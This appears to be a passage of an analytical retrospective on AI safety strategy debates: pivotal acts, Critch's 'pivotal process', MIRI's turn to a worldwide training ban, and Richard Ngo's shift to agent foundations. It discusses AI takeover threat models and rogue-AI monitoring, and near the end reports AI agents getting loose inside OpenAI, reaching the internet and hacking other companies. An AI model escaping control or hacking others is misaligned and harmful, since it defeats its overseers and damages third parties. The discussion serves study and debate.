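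That August, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions of Yudkowsky's list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The need for a pivotal act was among the points they disagreed with most. They accepted that someone has to end the acute risk period, but not that a small group has to do it in one discrete move. One thought that cooperation among Western AI laboratories might be enough, or at least buy time. Another suggested using narrow AI to help people cooperate. A third thought, contrary to the usual picture, that a tiny group would want to build the dangerous AGI and most of the world would support not building it.

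They were less united about whether a weak AI could carry out a pivotal act. Several agreed with Yudkowsky that it could not, if "pivotal act" meant a sudden action that transforms the strategic situation. So they disagreed mainly with the third step of his argument, that a careful group must stop the rest, and less with the fourth, about how much power this takes. Eight anonymous opinions from one company are weak evidence about whether Yudkowsky is right, but they show that people could share most of his fears about AI and still reject his conclusion about what to do.

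Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety, expressed a similar view in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin in December 2025. Shah saw some risk at the point where AIs first become able to take over, but he expected people to anticipate the problems and work on them step by step beforehand. Wiblin challenged this optimism, and they discussed why success in aligning current models is not strong evidence about superhuman ones.

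Another objection is that the concept replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. One critic compared AI safety to that of a nuclear power plant. A team of heroic firefighters might save a failing reactor, but most of a plant's safety comes from many layers of protection that each stop some failures from spreading. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one reader complained that the framing rules out modest options, such as a programme with a good chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously.

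Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that AGI has its own dynamics, and that the rarity of heroes in history is no reason to expect AGI to go well without them. He also thought that vague plans look hopeful mainly because nobody has worked out how they could fail. He gave about a 2–5% chance that, if anything saved the future, it would be a gradual process. His critic gave planned pivotal acts about the same odds, and the exchange settled little.

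Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that good AGIs would often fail to protect the world from bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, and people may not trust even a good AGI enough to let it do what is needed. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. That leaves extreme options, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, building a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AGIs that humans cannot correct.

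Byrnes's options don't have to be carried out by one small group, so he does not show that anyone needs a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense. But his argument suggests that a gradual approach must eventually lead to an equally drastic change. Christiano and the DeepMind researchers say more about how to begin than about what would keep the last reckless developer from building an AGI 20 years later.

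### The cost of planning one

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected for a different reason. He agreed with Yudkowsky that an act powerful enough to end the danger could not be made safe by keeping it weak. Yudkowsky concluded that somebody would have to align a dangerous system, but Critch saw this as a reason for nobody to try to end the danger alone.

Critch objects that intending a pivotal act does damage long before anyone has an AGI. If a laboratory plans to shut down its competitors by force, other institutions will not trust it, and its competitors will fear for their property and perhaps their lives, so they will hurry to build AGI first. Inside the laboratory, staff who have learned to think of themselves as "us against the world" may begin to suspect one another. If the group does get a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before someone else can intervene. Critch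 (2022) adds in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a chief executive would worry that an employee willing to break into other companies for the greater good might leave with a copy of the AGI and use it against his own employer.

Critch was willing for humanity to develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI laboratories were not the ones planning to build them. In place of a pivotal act, he proposed a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each make part of the change. His example was an "AI immune system" consisting of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One country might design the devices and others install them, so no single institution would change the whole world at once.

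In reply, Yudkowsky asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer on Earth, and what would happen to a country that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and that Critch's version sounded gentler only because it was vague.

The rest of the discussion partly supported him. A commenter who worked on secure systems sketched a monitoring network in which each computer could send only a fixed form of alert, which a person would review before anyone acted. A bigger problem than hacking was that nobody could say what a rogue AI looks like in network traffic, so the system might miss a real one or fire at an innocent data centre in another country. Critch had asked readers to assume that the immune system would work, because his point was about who should act. That assumption is reasonable for an illustration, but it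 leaves open whether a process with many participants could do the job at all.

Bensinger preferred to look for less destructive acts. He suggested using an AGI to build fast, accurate emulations of human brains and then running thousands of copies of the best thinkers. The copies could monitor AI projects around the world and step in locally before anything dangerous happened, without destroying property on a massive scale. This is milder than melting every GPU, but it would still give one group the power to watch and stop every other laboratory, so it does little to address Critch's worry about fear and racing.

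His stronger reply was that delay can also cause harm. In the early days of COVID, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked tests that might have been faulty. That prevented some harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more. Likewise, an AGI project that carefully waits for many partners to agree may be less likely to cause a disaster itself, but the delay gives a careless project more time to cause one. This argument assumes that careful projects will be behind or barely ahead. It also assumes that an AGI will destroy the world within a few years unless somebody intervenes, which Critch could doubt even if he accepted the rest of the reasoning.

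Bensinger also objected to making the subject taboo. He argued that even someone who thinks humanity has only a 10% chance of needing a pivotal act should want people to have thought about it carefully beforehand. This is a persuasive defence of open discussion, but a much weaker defence of a laboratory that adopts such a plan, because rivals mainly fear the laboratory's intentions.

One commenter thought these intentions hardly mattered, because a group with an aligned AGI would ask it for advice, and the AGI would talk the group out of a bad plan or into a good one. But a rival has to decide whether to race while that AGI doesn't yet exist, and it has little reason to trust that another company's AGI will be aligned. Governments would be in the same position. If there is a decent chance that they can control AI, a laboratory that secretly plans to overrule them reduces that chance. Critch's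 objection is much weaker only if a political solution is already close to hopeless, as Yudkowsky believed.

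## How have the participants' views changed since 2021?

Yudkowsky's and Ngo's views about AI itself have changed less than their strategies and jobs. Seventeen months after the October 2021 chat, Yudkowsky was publicly demanding the kind of political solution he had told Ngo would not come in time. Ngo lost much of his confidence in governance work and left it for the kind of theoretical research MIRI used to do.

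### From a careful group to a worldwide halt

*AGI Ruin*, from June 2022, is Yudkowsky's fullest statement of his views soon after the debate. He said he would accept an AGI without proof that it was safe, as long as it could carry out a pivotal act with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He doubted that anyone could manage even that on the first dangerous attempt. He considered the problem solvable, but not in the time available. He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

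One of Yudkowsky's points leads towards his later politics. He argued that if researchers could look inside a fairly weak AGI and see that it was planning to kill people, a responsible laboratory would refuse to run it, but a careless one would destroy the world two years later. In *AGI Ruin*, he still expected that only a group with its own AGI could stop the careless laboratory.

Yudkowsky had little hope by 1 April 2022, when he announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but he began it by writing that humanity obviously would not solve alignment "or even try very hard".

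In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in a magazine essay for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use, to be lowered as software improved. He also wanted states to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. In 2021 he had told Ngo and Shulman that measures like these would take the kind of cooperation seen in a world war.

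In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had allowed that holding back would work if hardware and software both stopped improving everywhere. The essay asked for something close to that, so the two do not flatly contradict each other. He thought that making superhuman AI safe might take 30 years or more, far longer than the two-year lead he had once imagined for a careful project. He also mentioned a small reason for hope, which was that friends had told him people outside the industry, on first hearing of the danger, tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI. This was a modest change in his beliefs about the public. The larger change was in what he thought worth trying, since he could call for a ban without expecting one.

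MIRI changed course along with Yudkowsky. According to its timeline, in 2024 it began expanding its communications team to reach policymakers and the public, and started a programme on technical AI governance. The same year it parted with its team working on agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed reasoning. By December 2025, it was describing two teams, one to alert the world and one to help policymakers respond, and said that stopping the race would require international coordination (MIRI 2025). In 2017 MIRI had wanted to help future developers choose designs they could align, but it now wanted them not to build superintelligence at all. Soares moved from executive director to president.

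### The book and its ban

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which leaves out many of the concepts and arguments of the 2021 debate. They argue that engineers grow modern AIs rather than design them. Engineers understand the training process but not the mind it produces, so they cannot choose what it will want. In their view, if that mind is much smarter than people and wants something even slightly different, it will get its way and people will not survive. The argument does not depend on whether today's models think deeply or shallowly, because it is about what happens once somebody builds a superintelligence by any method.

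Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They set the limit very low because nobody knows how much computing power is safe. At the 44-fold rate from the chat, a training run that needs 44,000 chips today would need only eight in about 16 years. The low limit makes the ban less vulnerable to a better algorithm, the danger Yudkowsky had stressed in 2021, but inspectors would have to deal with universities and small companies as well as a few giant data centres.

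Neither author has to give up the idea of a pivotal act to support such a ban, which is also meant to end the acute risk period, or at least suspend it. MIRI comes closest to a verdict on the idea in its governance work. *Announcing* (2026), a June 2026 MIRI newsletter, presents a sample treaty and calls a halt the only scenario MIRI had examined without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. MIRI also considered a US national project that would build superintelligence first and then use it to control everyone else's AI, and rejected it as too dangerous. That project closely resembles the careful group of 2021, with the addition of government backing.

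The rejection of acting first depends on how little anyone knows about alignment. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Soares and Yudkowsky, expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. If a group really knew how to align its AGI, the old argument for acting first could return. MIRI's current plan avoids Critch's complaint about laboratories that secretly prepare to shut down their rivals, because states would act openly under a treaty, but it still relies on force against anyone who refuses.

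### A year after the book

Soares is as pessimistic as he was in 2021. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that he sees more than a 50% chance that humanity has less than ten years left. He stopped paying into his retirement account about five years before the debate.

The book reached its intended audience. In their anniversary review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) count Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio among those who praised it, and note that a congressman held it up in the chambers of Congress. By the autumn, MIRI could cite AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees calling for a possible slowdown. It had also compiled statements by Chinese officials to show that China was willing to engage on AI governance. This is more political interest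 than Yudkowsky had led Ngo to expect, though it falls short of a treaty.

The review also recounts how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and, by July, were hacking other companies, including Hugging Face. These events support the book's claim that developers do not control the AIs they grow. They fit less well with Yudkowsky's 2021 claim to Ngo that AGI would keep making its owners richer until it killed everyone without warning. Agents that break out and get caught are a warning, and governments have had months to act on it. Yudkowsky could answer that a more capable system would not get caught, but that is a reason to take this warning seriously rather than wait for a better one.

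### Ngo leaves governance

Ngo stayed at OpenAI for three more years. In 2022 he wrote *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, which explained to machine-learning researchers how AIs trained by current methods might learn to deceive people and seek power. He left in November 2024. He had joined to work with Miles Brundage, who had just left, and he told colleagues that the events of the previous year had made it harder to trust that his work there would do good in the long term. By then he had taken up agent foundations, after being fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in the field. He gave up governance for theory in the same year that MIRI did the reverse.

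Ngo has also turned against his own paper. In February 2026, his *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* argued that machine learning and alignment research had used different ontologies, meaning different basic concepts for describing what an AI is and does. Machine-learning researchers traditionally gave a system a goal by writing a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. Even the idea of telling an AI what to do in ordinary language did not fit their ontology. Alignment researchers spent years translating their ideas into machine-learning terms, and Ngo thinks this sometimes confused them.

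One of his examples is the term "goal misgeneralization", which describes an AI learning a goal that fits its training and then pursuing the wrong thing in a new setting. The term suggests that there was a correct way to generalise and the AI missed it. Ngo thinks the real difficulty is that nobody has defined correct generalisation.

Ngo was among those who had pushed for this engagement, and he now considers doing so "a significant mistake". He grants that machine-learning researchers are good at making others more precise, but complains that "scheming", "AGI timelines" and other terms alignment researchers now rely on are too vague to think with. The "deep generality" that he and Yudkowsky failed to define precisely in 2021 has the same problem.

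One commenter on the post defended the ordinary safety work that Ngo finds unpromising. The commenter argued that if AIs will soon be doing AI research, it matters a great deal whether current models are aligned, and researchers can work on that directly. Another said that the researchers he knew did not treat scheming as a yes-or-no matter, and that experiments on honesty should not have to wait for a scientific theory of it. These are good reasons to keep experimenting, but they do not clarify the vague terms.

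### Did alignment research speed up AI?

In summer 2026, Ngo began a series of posts about the past decade of alignment research. The second, *What just happened?* (2026), argues that researchers who wanted to make AI safe did a great deal to make it more powerful.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano and others developed it at OpenAI as a first step towards supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors, and it later helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use. ChatGPT's direct predecessor was WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, and one researcher from the period described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". OpenAI had also treated WebGPT partly as an alignment project, reasoning that a model able to look things up would be more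 honest.

Ngo tells similar stories about the other leading companies. DeepMind paid little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI and warned that it was falling behind. Anthropic's first paper presented work on a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as alignment research, but such assistants barely existed yet, so the researchers were inventing the technology they proposed to align.

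Christiano has denied that RLHF mattered much to ChatGPT's impact, and thinks training on examples of good conversation would have had a very similar effect. Ngo disagrees, and his view has support from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said of his company's experience, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

Many of these researchers had a justification that Ngo now rejects. They worried about an "overhang", a stock of unused resources that could produce a sudden jump in capability. If chips pile up while software stands still, for example, one good idea may suddenly have an enormous effect. It therefore seemed safer to make progress early and use up the easy gains. Ngo objects that each group assumed some other input would stay scarce and slow progress later, while another group was finding reasons to speed up that input too. Ngo himself had believed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief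 executive, who used to say that faster progress on algorithms would ease the overhang in computing power. He stopped believing this when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

Ngo's account of who built what is persuasive, but his inferences about motives are less so. Some researchers had argued that language models were a safer path to AGI than reinforcement learning. Researchers at all three companies then added reinforcement learning to language models, which Ngo takes as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But people could sincerely fear the agents that DeepMind was training from scratch in simulated worlds and still think that adding a little feedback to a language model was fairly safe.

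He is confident that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend should not be trusted with great power, but he does not claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world.

Ngo writes that events have vindicated Christiano's arguments for a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally predicted, as well as Christiano's idea that developers could get close to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He does not expect a "software-only singularity", in which AIs improve their own software so quickly that progress accelerates dramatically without more chips. His view of takeoff is largely unchanged since the debate. He now favors the kind of research Yudkowsky once championed, but still rejects Yudkowsky's takeoff forecasts. He wants to use a theory of agency to align neural networks that other people will build anyway.

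### What is left of his political hopes

In 2021, Ngo expected a government effort on the scale of the COVID response. In the first post of the 2026 series, he writes that most governance measures are especially likely to backfire because modern politics is so adversarial. He thinks a pause could be extremely good, but that governments could easily carry it out in very bad ways. He also describes how safety advocates tried to win over Silicon Valley, then machine-learning researchers, and finally the US government, with results he considers largely regrettable.

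Ngo thinks justified trust between the main players, such as rival AI companies or the United States and China, is the only political aim reliable enough to plan around. This retains part of the idea behind the joint US–China project he suggested in 2021. He has become much more doubtful that getting a government to take AGI seriously is progress in itself. Such a government may decide to race, or may use AI to concentrate its own power, which worries him more than terrorists do.

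That puts him at odds with MIRI's new strategy of alerting policymakers. He admires the courage of the people campaigning to pause or stop AI and is more excited about them than about the rest of the field. But he does not think they can reliably tell which of their proposals would push the world towards dictatorship. That worry is fair when applied to a treaty that monitors anyone with more than eight chips. However, he has not explained how his alternative, trust between two governments, would stop a third party from building the dangerous system.

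### Replies to the retrospective

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had taken part in these discussions since before MIRI had its present name, said that Ngo was too kind to MIRI. MIRI had planned to have a small team build a self-improving Friendly AI, and Dai thought this was also bad strategy. Ngo had criticised the foundation Open Philanthropy for giving MIRI only $3.75 million in 2017 and OpenAI $30 million. Dai answered that more money for MIRI in 2016 would have funded the Friendly AI plan.

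Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan by then. Dai cited its stated intentions from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and a former employee's account that MIRI had been recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. Dai conceded that by 2016 MIRI was turning to a more limited AGI for a pivotal act. Ngo defended MIRI's strategy as having "failed gracefully", because its first step was to understand agency, and when that proved too hard, nobody had built anything dangerous. In his next post, Ngo cited Dai's comment and wrote that, as he understood it, MIRI had indeed been trying to build AGI itself. That makes the early MIRI less of an example to follow than his first post suggested, even if its failure did less harm.

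Another commenter explained the whole decade more simply, saying that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment. Anyone who drew attention to AGI would also inspire some people to race towards it. If no available route would have given a much better balance between capabilities and alignment, it is not clear that anyone made a mistake. This probably explains much of what happened, but not why people who could see the balance getting worse kept helping the companies, or why a funder worried about AI gave OpenAI eight times as much as MIRI.

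A third commenter was more optimistic, and thought that technical safety work had become surprisingly good and that events had confirmed the outlook of Christiano and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Ngo found this bizarre after a summer of autonomous hacking. He also pointed out that some of the work the commenter admired was much closer to agent foundations than to anything the companies had promoted.

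Readers pressed Ngo hardest on agent foundations. A mathematician who had contributed the main idea behind one of its best-known results saw little connection between the field and the AIs companies are building, and called it only "an extremely fun field". Another reader doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence could have a theory as clean as those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, which is true but isn't evidence that such a theory exists for intelligence.

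A further objection to Ngo's view is that if a theory explained how intelligent agents work, developers could use it to build more powerful ones, just as they used RLHF. Ngo called this a deep gap in his argument that he still had to bridge. He believes that theory helps alignment more than capabilities, but the researchers he criticises once believed the same about their own work.
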